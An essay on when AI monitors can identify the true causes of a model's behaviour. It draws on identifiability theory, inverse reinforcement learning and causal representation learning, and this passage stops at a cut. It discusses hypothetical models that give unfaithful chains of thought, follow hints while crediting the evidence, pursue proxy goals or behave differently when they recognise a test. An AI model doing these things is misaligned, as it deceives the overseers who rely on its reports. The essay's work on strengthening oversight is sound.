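# When a monitor can recover the true latent causes of a model's behaviour

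## What does it mean to recover the true cause of a model's behaviour?

In statistics and econometrics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Identifiability matters wherever people try to infer something they cannot observe from something they can, such as the prevalence of a disease from imperfect tests. It now matters for artificial intelligence because developers want to know why a model acted as it did, and nobody observes the reason directly.

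*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of identification in economics, recounts the textbook case. In 1915, the economist Philip Wright pointed out that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Each recorded price and quantity is a point where supply and demand cross, so the points alone do not reveal which curve moved. Economists gave the problem its early formal definitions around 1950. Anyone who tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its outputs faces much the same problem, because each output reflects several influences combined and they must work out which ones caused the behaviour.

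### The monitor and its evidence

A monitor is a person or system that infers something about an AI model from the evidence available. It may be another language model or an engineer with a log file. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists the evidence a monitor might receive: the monitored model's actions and outputs (together, its behaviour), its activations, and its chain of thought. An activation is the vector of numbers inside the model at a given layer and token. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning the model produces before its answer.

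A monitor can collect any of these passively, or it can intervene by changing an input, a reasoning step or an activation to see what else changes. Evidence from interventions can settle questions that passive evidence of the same kind leaves open.

Whether a cause is recoverable depends on the kind of evidence available, so we have to specify that first. Lewbel's definition depends on whether what is "knowable from unlimited amounts of whatever type of data we have" determines the quantity of interest. For example, a monitor that edits prompts can sometimes recover a cause that one that only reads answers cannot.

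### Causes and rationales

For example, a model might answer questions with two options, A and B. Each prompt contains evidence, such as a passage to read, and a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours A. The monitor's task is to determine whether the model bases its answers on the evidence or the hint.

A structural causal model makes the question precise. It is a list of variables with a rule for each, which computes that variable from its direct causes and some random noise. The hinted question needs four variables:

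- E, the option that the evidence supports;
- H, the option that the hint names;
- R, the reason, which is either "evidence" or "hint";
- Y, the model's answer.

Y equals E if R is "evidence" and H if R is "hint", except that in 10% of cases a slip flips the answer to the other option. For now, R has the same value on every question. R is a latent cause, meaning an unobserved variable that helped produce the behaviour.

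Saying that R is "hint" means that, apart from slips, the answer would have changed to match the hint if the hint had given the other option. Causal theorists write this kind of intervention as do(H = B). They replace the rule for H with the constant B, leave the other rules unchanged, and see what Y becomes.

A rationale is a statement of why the model behaved as it did, whether the model wrote it or a monitor inferred it. It is true if it names the actual value of R, and plausible if a reader finds that it fits the answer. Plausibility is a much weaker property, because a paragraph that weighs the passage and arrives at A reads equally well whichever value R had. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the statistics behind explanations of neural networks, makes the general point that many plausible natural-language explanations can rationalise the same behaviour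 after the fact.

R is harder to determine in a real network than in the toy. *Dead Salmons* treats the network itself as a structural causal model, with activations as the variables and the computation graph as the causal graph. Someone who has the weights therefore knows that causal model completely but still doesn't know R, because R is a coarser variable that would have to correspond to some pattern among the activations, and nobody has specified which one. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem. A structural causal model generates latent variables Z\*, and the observer sees only X = g\*(Z\*), where the mixing function g\* is unknown.

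A network may not have a single reason for its answer. *Dead Salmons* holds that no one explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But once someone has fixed which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to score its errors, the best explanation is an objective property of the system. A realist who thinks the network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that shows which algorithm that is. On either view, there is a fact about whether changing the hint would have changed the model's answer to the hinted question.

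### The definition

Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an entry in the *New Palgrave* dictionary of economics, give the standard definition in two steps. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the observed data. A function of the parameters is identifiable if all observationally equivalent structures give it the same value. For a monitor this becomes: a fact g about the monitored model is identifiable from a kind of evidence if, for any two candidate explanations S and S′,

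P(evidence | S) = P(evidence | S′) for all possible evidence implies g(S) = g(S′).

In their example, X has a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂. Suppose unlimited data show that this mean is 3. The pair (5, 2) fits, and so does (103, 100), so neither μ₁ nor μ₂ is identifiable, although their difference and the variance of X are. If we also assume that μ₂ = 3μ₁, the only pair that fits is (−1.5, −4.5). The data did not change, so these values are correct only if the assumption is.

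An equivalence class is the set of all explanations that we cannot tell apart using a given kind of evidence. In the subtraction example, it is every pair of numbers whose difference is 3. In the hinted question, if the monitor sees only cases where the evidence and the hint agree, the class contains both "it followed the evidence" and "it followed the hint". The monitor can identify the slip rate from those cases, but not R. Asking whether a model is identifiable is therefore usually too coarse, because even in a small model the monitor can recover some facts but not others.

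Equivalence classes shrink as the evidence gets richer. *Dead Salmons* proves a version of this: if some candidate answers every query about the system exactly, adding queries can only remove candidates from the set that fits perfectly. When several remain, it recommends reporting the whole class. A monitor that presents one member as the finding goes beyond its evidence.

Some differences within a class are harmless. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) imagine a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. Two internal models of the scene may store the blocks in opposite slots. If the swap is consistent, including in the relations and the effects of actions, the two models make identical predictions and decisions. Strong identifiability would still count them as different, because it requires the models to be literally equal. Kori and Russo therefore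 define identifiability up to equivalence, which lets models that imply the same evidence differ only by transformations that preserve what matters for the task. For latent variables, the transformations usually allowed are reordering and rescaling.

Suppose R varies from question to question, and a statistical method finds that the model has two modes of answering, "mode 1" and "mode 2". The method has recovered R up to relabelling, since the two names could be swapped, along with everything attached to them, without changing anything. To call mode 2 "followed the hint", the monitor needs an anchor, meaning outside evidence that ties the variable to its meaning, such as a few cases whose true cause is known. Without one, it could attach the English descriptions to the wrong modes, which would reverse every report.

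### A thousand cases, then one

Suppose the monitor starts with even odds between the two explanations, then watches 1,000 questions on which the evidence and the hint point to the same answer. The model gives that answer about 900 times. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

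| What the monitor sees | Probability if it followed the evidence | Probability if it followed the hint | Likelihood ratio, hint to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to A, answer A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both point to A, answer B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Evidence A, hint B, answer B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Evidence A, hint B, answer A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 |

All 1,000 cases match one of the first two rows, or one of those rows with A and B swapped. Each case multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay at 50:50. A monitor that started at 20:1 in favour of the evidence would finish at 20:1.

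The monitor then sees one case where the evidence supports A, the hint names B, and the model answers B. The odds move to 9:1 for the hint. A second case with the same outcome would move them to 81:1, while the opposite outcome would return them to even. The odds also depend on the monitor's prior belief. A monitor that started at 99:1 for the evidence would still be at 11:1 for the evidence after the first case. They depend on the noise as well. With four options and slips spread evenly over the other three, a model following the evidence would choose the hinted option only one time in thirty, so the first case would move even odds to 27:1 for the hint.

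The thousand agreeing cases can help the monitor estimate how often the model slips. Suppose the model follows the hint on an unknown fraction λ of questions, and the monitor knows only that the slip rate is below one half. On conflicting questions, the model picks the hinted option 30% of the time. Those cases alone are consistent with any λ from 0 (the model always follows the evidence and slips 30% of the time) to 0.3 (it never slips). This is partial identification, meaning the evidence narrows the answer to a range. If slips are equally common on both kinds of question, the agreeing cases show that the slip rate is 10%. Then 0.3 = 0.1 + 0.8λ, so λ is 0.25.

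*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) runs this experiment on real models to test whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The transcript doesn't show whether it did, so Denamganaï takes the ground truth from a second run without the hint. Deleting the hint can distinguish a model that follows hints from one that ignores them only if the hint pointed away from the answer the model would otherwise give. If the hint agreed with that answer, both models would give the same answer after the deletion as before, even if the first obeys any hint it finds and reads the evidence only when there is none.

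### Why the odds cannot move

The arithmetic holds for any equivalence class. Let S₁ and S₂ be two explanations in the same class, and let D be any body of evidence of the relevant kind, however large. By Bayes' theorem,

P(S₁ | D) / P(S₂ | D) = [P(D | S₁) / P(D | S₂)] × [P(S₁) / P(S₂)].

Observational equivalence means that P(D | S₁) = P(D | S₂), so the first factor on the right is 1. Within an equivalence class, posterior odds therefore equal prior odds, regardless of the size of D or the ability of the monitor. A more capable monitor may have better prior knowledge of how models tend to work, which can help a lot, but it cannot use D to distinguish S₁ from S₂.

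Statisticians know the result in several forms. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, splits the unknowns into a part φ that fixes the distribution of the data and a remainder ψ. The data do not change the distribution of ψ given φ, however large the sample. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, calls this the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch". One can always compute a posterior from a proper prior, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. People with different priors normally converge on an identified quantity as data accumulate. They need not converge on an unidentified one because, as *Estimation Under Ambiguity* notes, the effect of the prior does not disappear in large samples.

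Gustafson's work also shows that the probability of each explanation in a class can rise or fall even though the odds within the class stay fixed. Suppose the hinted question has a third explanation, that the model guesses at random, and the monitor starts with 60% on guessing and 20% on each of the other two. After 1,000 agreeing cases with 900 matches, the data favour each of the other two over guessing by a factor of about 10 to the power 160, and both rise from 20% to 50%. To someone tracking only the probability of "it followed the evidence", the data would seem to have confirmed that explanation, when they had only ruled out guessing.

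### Errors that more data can cure

Ordinary estimation error, by contrast, shrinks with more data. The slip rate in the hinted question is identifiable, and a monitor estimates it from agreeing cases with a standard error of 3 percentage points after 100 cases, about 1 after 1,000, and 0.3 after 10,000. Those cases do not reduce uncertainty about R at all. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) notes that without identification, even an infinite amount of data would not reveal the true value. A narrow error bar on a monitor's accuracy is therefore little evidence that its account of the reasons is right.

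Misspecification is a separate fault. Lewbel defines it as the case in which no candidate implies the data's actual distribution, so the truth is not among the candidates. Suppose the model answers A every time. If A is correct on half of the agreeing questions, the model matches the expected answer 500 times in 1,000. Under both stories, it should match about 900 times, so both are wrong. More data expose this fault, at least when the monitor checks the relevant feature of the data. If A were correct on 90% of the questions, the total would be 900, as expected under both stories. A monitor would then have to check which questions the model got wrong to notice that the correct answer to all of them was B. *Dead Salmons* lists four ways interpretability claims can fail: estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made.

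Non-identifiability is hard to detect in practice because it produces no such warning. Both candidate reasons fit the thousand cases, so a monitor that considered only one of them would still get an excellent fit.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

In research on chains of thought, faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale matches the process that produced the behaviour, while monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can predict a property of interest from the evidence it is given. OpenAI treats monitorability as depending on the monitor as well as the model. A chain of thought can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, suppose a model mentions the professor whenever the hint decides its answer, then invents a derivation from the passage. Its reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor could learn to detect hint-following from the mention alone. *Learning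 to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a chain of thought can misstate how the model reached its answer and still give a monitor useful evidence.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for gaps between faithfulness and monitorability in both directions. In one study they added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly told changed answers from unchanged ones on a small set of cases, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified even though the monitoring worked.

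Their other study concerned security flaws in code. Removing a direction in the model's activations associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step had a causal role. Li and colleagues do not present it as full proof of faithfulness, so this study is weaker evidence than the other one. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its accuracy was 0.42, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 0.53. This shows that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to unfaithful reasoning.

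Faithfulness is the harder of the two to measure because it concerns a computation that nobody observes directly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore measures it through behaviour. A second model sees the original answer and chain of thought, then predicts the first model's answer to a similar but altered question. The score is how much the chain of thought improves the accuracy of these predictions, so it depends on which alterations the researchers choose. For example, suppose a model follows a hint, but its chain of thought attributes the answer to the evidence. This false explanation will mislead the predictor only on altered questions where the hint and the evidence point to different answers.

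## Why does behaviour alone not fix the reason behind it?

Suppose the monitor collects enough conflicting cases to establish that the model follows the professor's remark. Those cases still don't show why. The model may aim to agree with authorities, or it may aim to answer correctly and believe that professors are nearly always right. It would give the same answers either way, but it would give an answer it believed was wrong only if it aimed to agree with authorities.

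People usually get around this problem by assuming they know either the goal or the belief. If we assume a dog wants food, we can infer from its movements where it thinks the food is. But we are often unsure of both an AI system's goals and its beliefs, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that this leaves explanations of its actions badly underdetermined.

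Most of the relevant theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goal from what it does. The goal takes the form of a reward function R, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. (In the hinted question R stood for the reason. In this section it always means a reward.)

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state of the environment. The best policy maximises total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, it fits a policy π exactly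 when, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sums run over next states s′ and V(s′) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards if it keeps following π. In words, no other action leads anywhere better. Doubling the reward doubles V and changes nothing. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality with equality, so it fits every possible policy. Early algorithms dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. That is a convention for picking one member of the equivalence class, and the behaviour gives no support for it.

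Some of the other rewards that fit the behaviour are less obviously wrong than the zero reward. Potential shaping produces such rewards by taking any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ at the starting state, so the return of every run from the same start shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. For example, suppose a coding agent reads a file and then finishes its task, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10 for finishing. Its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 once the agent has read the file and 0 otherwise, the agent gets 4.5 for reading the file and 5 for finishing, and its return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is again 9. A monitor that settled on the second reward would report that the agent likes reading files. The fact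 that the agent never reads the file twice would not refute this, because a second reading earns −0.5 under the shaped reward.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. An agent that always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best, so any change to the reward that preserves the set of best actions goes undetected. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more, provided we know how it makes them. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If β is 1 and the agent prefers one action to another 73% of the time, the first is worth about 1 unit more. The mistakes therefore reveal how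 much the actions differ in value, but they can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, by a redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps its average the same, or by both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends an earlier result of this kind to much more general environments. In its setting, the reward depends only on state and action, and can be identified up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the agent reaches with probability zero.

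Most sources of data are good enough for a monitor that only has to predict the best policy in the same environment, despite the remaining ambiguity. The ambiguity is much more dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 fit the behaviour as well as rewards of 101 and −99, because both average 1. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the averages are 1 and 81. If it becomes 10% likely, they are 1 and −79. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected value. The proof applies only when rewards can depend on the outcome as well as the action.

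### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

These results all assume that we know how the agent turns its goals into actions. In the Boltzmann example, a β of 2 and a difference of half a unit would also produce the 73%, so even the size we infer for a preference depends on how reliable we assume the agent is.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if we don't assume the agent is rational. They had humans in mind, who are irrational in systematic ways. They define a planner p as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so p contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer's task is to recover the pair from π.

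Leaving slips aside, here are four pairs that all yield a model that gives the hinted answer.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the highest reward | R: 1 for the hinted option, 0 for the other |
| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lowest reward | −R: −1 for the hinted option, 0 for the other |
| Indifferent: gives the hinted option whatever the reward | 0 for both options |
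| Biased: tries to maximise reward but trusts professors too much | 1 for the correct option, 0 for the other |

The construction works for any policy π. For the anti-rational pair, let −p be the planner that maps each reward to the policy p produces from its negative. If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so whenever (p, R) fits the policy, (−p, −R) does too. The indifferent planner returns π for every reward, so we can pair it with any reward and still get π. This proves the paper's no-free-lunch theorem, which states that every reward function is compatible with every policy.

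The proof is trivial, but the conclusion is stronger than the earlier ambiguity results. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so observing more behaviour could not help. The result also matters in practice to anyone who wants to act on the inferred goal, because whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour makes that policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

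### Why simplicity does not pick the intended pair

The natural response is that the indifferent planner is a cheat, and that a sensible observer would prefer simpler explanations. Scientists rely on such a preference all the time when several theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object in question. Their argument has three steps:

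1. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Given a pair, a very short extra instruction ("apply p to R") produces π, so a program for the pair is nearly a program for π.
2. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. Given π, a short instruction builds the indifferent planner with zero reward. Another builds a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward. They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
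3. The pair we would intuitively call correct is more complex than these, because it must also specify which of the agent's habits are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

If the third step holds, a preference for simplicity favours a wrong answer. The standard prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length, so if listing the agent's biases took 100 bits, the initial odds against the intended pair would be about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

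They prove the first two steps for any programming language in which the short instructions are in fact short. Some condition like this is necessary, because we could always design a language in which the intended pair is the single symbol 0. The third step is a conjecture with uneven support. Anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct account would have to include the size of the difference. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and nobody has found a simple method for separating human goals from human errors.

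These points show that the intended pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. If human behaviour comes from a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might compute both, and the intended pair would then have about as short a description as any other pair. The best answer to this objection is that the intended pair also specifies how far each action falls short of the agent's own goals, which the policy does not. That information adds no complexity only if some short program can extract it from the policy. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence for the conjecture, though not very strong.

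The argument from the sign-reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing two signs takes a very short instruction, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) have nearly the same complexity, even though they attribute opposite goals to the agent. A gap of ten bits would favour one pair by about 1,000 to 1, but a gap that small could easily change direction if we switched to a different reasonable programming language, so the result would depend on the choice of language. Other measures don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that adding running time to the measure still leaves degenerate pairs near the top, and requiring only the reward to be simple favours a reward of zero.

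### What breaks the tie

People attribute goals to each other every day and often agree, so they must be using something besides behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions. They are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably on them. One such assumption, that people mostly do things that serve their goals, rules out the anti-rational planner. For a monitor, the practical question is how strong the assumptions must be and how much goes wrong if they are false.

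Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner and inferred the rewards by fitting the agents' choices. They then checked how much true reward good planning with the inferred rewards would earn.

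With only the assumption that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, learning the planner and reward together from scratch gave rewards that earned 2.6% of the maximum on average. The figure rose to 86.4% when the planner started as an optimal one and then adapted, and to 89.5% when the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. These known rewards are anchors in the sense of the previous section.

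The method that learned from scratch also predicted the agents' actions best. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that began with an optimal planner. Yet the goal it inferred was nearly worthless, and a monitor that judged explanations by predictive accuracy would have chosen this method's explanation.

A false assumption about how an agent plans can also make the inferred rewards much worse. When Shah and colleagues replaced the neural network with an exact planner that matched the optimal agent, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum. When they used the same planner on an agent that followed the Boltzmann rule, the figure fell to 8.7%. Knowing the planner solves most of the problem, but we can't tell from behaviour alone whether we have the right one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) argues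 more generally that methods that use only behaviour must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards become actions.

The other way to break the tie is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. These goals are exact opposites, but we can tell them apart if we can read her algorithm. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when the chance is below one half, she wants to lose.

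This is the more promising reply for AI, because developers can inspect a network's activations but not Alice's mind. But the inference works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and a network's activations come without labels. The network also may not contain separate parts that correspond to a planner and a reward. Structural knowledge therefore replaces an assumption about rationality with one about what the internal variables mean, though experiments on the network can at least test the new assumption.

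### Bounds on behaviour in new settings

A monitor might not care about the goal as such if it could predict what the model will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how far this is possible for an agent whose planner and goal we do know. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent has a world model, which they represent as a structural causal model, and always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to it.
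- The observer can see that utility in the data.
- The agent is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in the training environment match the effects that really occur there.

The rest of the world model remains unknown, and it can change the AI's decisions. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A variable Z, which describes the patient's blood pressure, is 1 for 40% of patients. Developers then consider using the AI for people who take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for everyone. The researchers construct two world models that agree on everything the AI has seen but recommend different treatments for these patients.

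| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, both world models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Z set to 1, first world model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Z set to 1, second world model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

We can find the range of possible preferences by splitting the patients into two groups. For the 40% whose Z was already 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time, which adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what happens when Z is 1, so they could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The AI's preference for treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. With no data it would lie between −1 and 1, so the behaviour narrows the range but doesn't determine which treatment the AI would choose.

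Their first theorem turns this into an exact test. When utility is 0 or 1 and the AI has no further information about the patient, an observer can rule out decision d\* if and only if, for some other decision d,

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) − P_d\*(Z = z, Y = 1) > 1 − P_d\*(Z = z),

where Y is the utility and P_d is the distribution of outcomes when the AI chooses d. The left side is the advantage of d in cases like the new setting, and the right side is the share of cases unlike it. In the medical example, the test asks whether 0.2 exceeds 0.6. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had Z = 1, with the same success rates among them, the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

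The bounds depend heavily on how much the observer knows about the change. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have recorded. Behaviour also can't reveal some of the AI's beliefs about the original environment. Suppose we want to know whether the AI thinks a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group, which is one definition of unfairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that the possible values for this believed difference always span a range of width 1 that includes zero, so behaviour can never show that the AI believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes the decision is nearly fair.

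Real models will not satisfy the assumptions exactly, and relaxing them widens the bounds. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit on its preference for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI pursues a proxy that is present in at least 90% of the cases where the measured utility is present, the limit is −0.64. With no assumed link between the proxy and the measured utility, the limit falls to −1 and the data no longer constrain the preference. This case is the most worrying for language models, because developers know what they rewarded in training but not what the model came to pursue.

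The bounds are also worst cases, because they allow for every world model that fits the data, including some that no training process would be likely to produce. A monitor could predict more if there were good reason to rule out those models, but that reason would have to come from outside the recorded behaviour.

### What more behaviour can settle

Varied behaviour is very useful once we assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observing optimal policies under every possible set of transition probabilities removes the ambiguity that comes from seeing only one environment. Only the unit and zero point of the reward remain undetermined, which is harmless. Skalse and colleagues also expect data from several environments to help more than mixing types of data from one. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds tighten if the agent is grounded in several domains.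 Even imperfect agents can be informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a condition under which finitely many of them are enough, though the observer is also told how far each one is from optimal.

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested whether classifiers could infer the motivations and beliefs of simulated language-model agents from their actions. Each agent had one of 36 assigned combinations of motivation and belief system. The classifiers identified the motivation almost perfectly but the full combination only 34.0% of the time, against about 3% by chance, and all of the difficulty was in identifying the belief system. The success with motivations doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the researchers had assigned the profiles and so had correct labels, which a monitor of a deployed model lacks. A better classifier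 might also reduce some of the errors on belief systems.

For the hinted question, the obvious next experiment is to tell the model that this professor is often wrong. The model should stop following the hint if it wanted the correct answer and merely trusted professors, and keep following it if it wanted to agree with authorities. This is a good test and a monitor should run it, but it separates the two explanations only if the model acts sensibly on what it is told. If the model stops, someone could still say that it wants to agree with authorities but no longer counts this professor as one. Each further experiment can make such an explanation more contrived, and at some point we would reasonably stop believing it, but that judgement would rely on a view about how minds like this one work.

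If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, a monitor used only for forecasting can ignore the difference. But a monitor sees only some situations, and a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave differently when it is not. The difference also matters when someone changes the model. Suppose developers train away a model's excessive trust in professors without changing its goals. The model would now give more correct answers if that was its goal, but would keep agreeing with professors if its goal was to agree with authorities. The developers could not have determined from its earlier behaviour which goal it had.

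## Which assumptions make a hidden cause unique?

A monitor can get from a model's behaviour or activations to a single explanation only under assumptions about how the hidden causes work. The monitor has access only to the data X = f(Z), where Z is the latent causes and f is the unknown function that mixes them. Causal representation learning studies when X determines Z and the causal relations among its variables.

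Without assumptions, the data never determine the hidden causes uniquely. Suppose a mixing function f turns the causes Z into the data, and let ξ be any reversible way of recoding the causes. Then f(Z) = f(ξ⁻¹(ξ(Z))), so the recoded causes ξ(Z) produce exactly the same data through a different mixing function, f∘ξ⁻¹. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) uses this argument to show that the causes can't be uniquely recovered unless we restrict the mixing function and the distribution of the causes. Each assumption below excludes some recodings. Ideally, only harmless ones remain, such as listing the causes in a different order.

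### Two causes in a linear mixture

Suppose two quantities vary from question to question inside a model. Z₁ is the weight it gives to the professor's remark, and Z₂ is how clear it finds the passage. They are independent, and each has a standard normal (or Gaussian) distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The monitor can't see them, but it records two entries of an activation:

x₁ = 2Z₁ + Z₂ and x₂ = Z₁ + 2Z₂.

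Now rotate the causes by 45 degrees:

W₁ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 and W₂ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2.

Both have variance 1, and their covariance is (Var Z₁ − Var Z₂)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so W₁ and W₂ are independent standard normals too. In terms of them, the activation is

x₁ = (W₁ + 3W₂)/√2 and x₂ = (−W₁ + 3W₂)/√2.

Under either description, x₁ and x₂ have mean 0, variance 5 and covariance 4. These values completely determine a normal distribution, so we can't tell the descriptions apart, however much data we have. Rotating the causes by any other angle gives the same distribution, because the density of two independent standard normals depends only on the distance from the origin. But W₂ is an equal blend of deference to the professor and clarity of the passage, so a monitor that reported it as a single cause would be wrong about what drives the model.

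If the causes are not normal, the rotation makes them dependent. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. After the rotation, W₁ and W₂ take the values −√2, 0 and √2. They are still uncorrelated, but whenever W₁ is 0, W₂ is not, so they are not independent and we can reject them as the causes. The only rotations that preserve independence are multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the causes or flip their signs.

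Independent component analysis, the standard method for undoing such mixtures, relies on this. Its main theorem is that if independent causes are mixed by an invertible linear function and at most one of them is normal, unlimited data determine all of them up to order and scale. The scale cannot be determined because doubling Z₁ and halving its coefficients leaves the data unchanged. Many algorithms search for the directions in which the data are least normal, since sums of independent variables tend to be closer to normal than the variables themselves. For example, the average fourth power is 1 for the ±1 causes and 2 for their rotated versions, which is closer to the value of 3 for a normal variable with the same variance of 1.

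### Nonlinear mixtures

Neural networks mix causes nonlinearly, and knowing that the causes are not normal then no longer helps to identify them. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to a standard normal by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. For example, (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 1), rotates to (−0.71, 0.71), and returns as (0.24, 0.76). The new causes are also independent and uniform. Every step is reversible, so an unrestricted nonlinear f can undo them all and produce the same data from the new causes. The same method works for any independent causes with continuous distributions.

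Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear independent component analysis has no unique solution without further assumptions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends this result to variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to generate data from a small set of latent variables. It proves that such a model is unidentifiable under any fixed distribution of its latent variables. Locatello and colleagues (2019) had already seen the problem in experiments. Training matches the network's distribution of outputs to the data but doesn't determine which latent values go with which outputs, so even a perfect fit is no evidence that the latent variables are the real causes.

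### Conditions that change the causes

One way to restore uniqueness is to observe an extra variable u that changes how the causes are distributed. This variable could be a class label, the time, or, for a monitor, the version of the prompt the model received.

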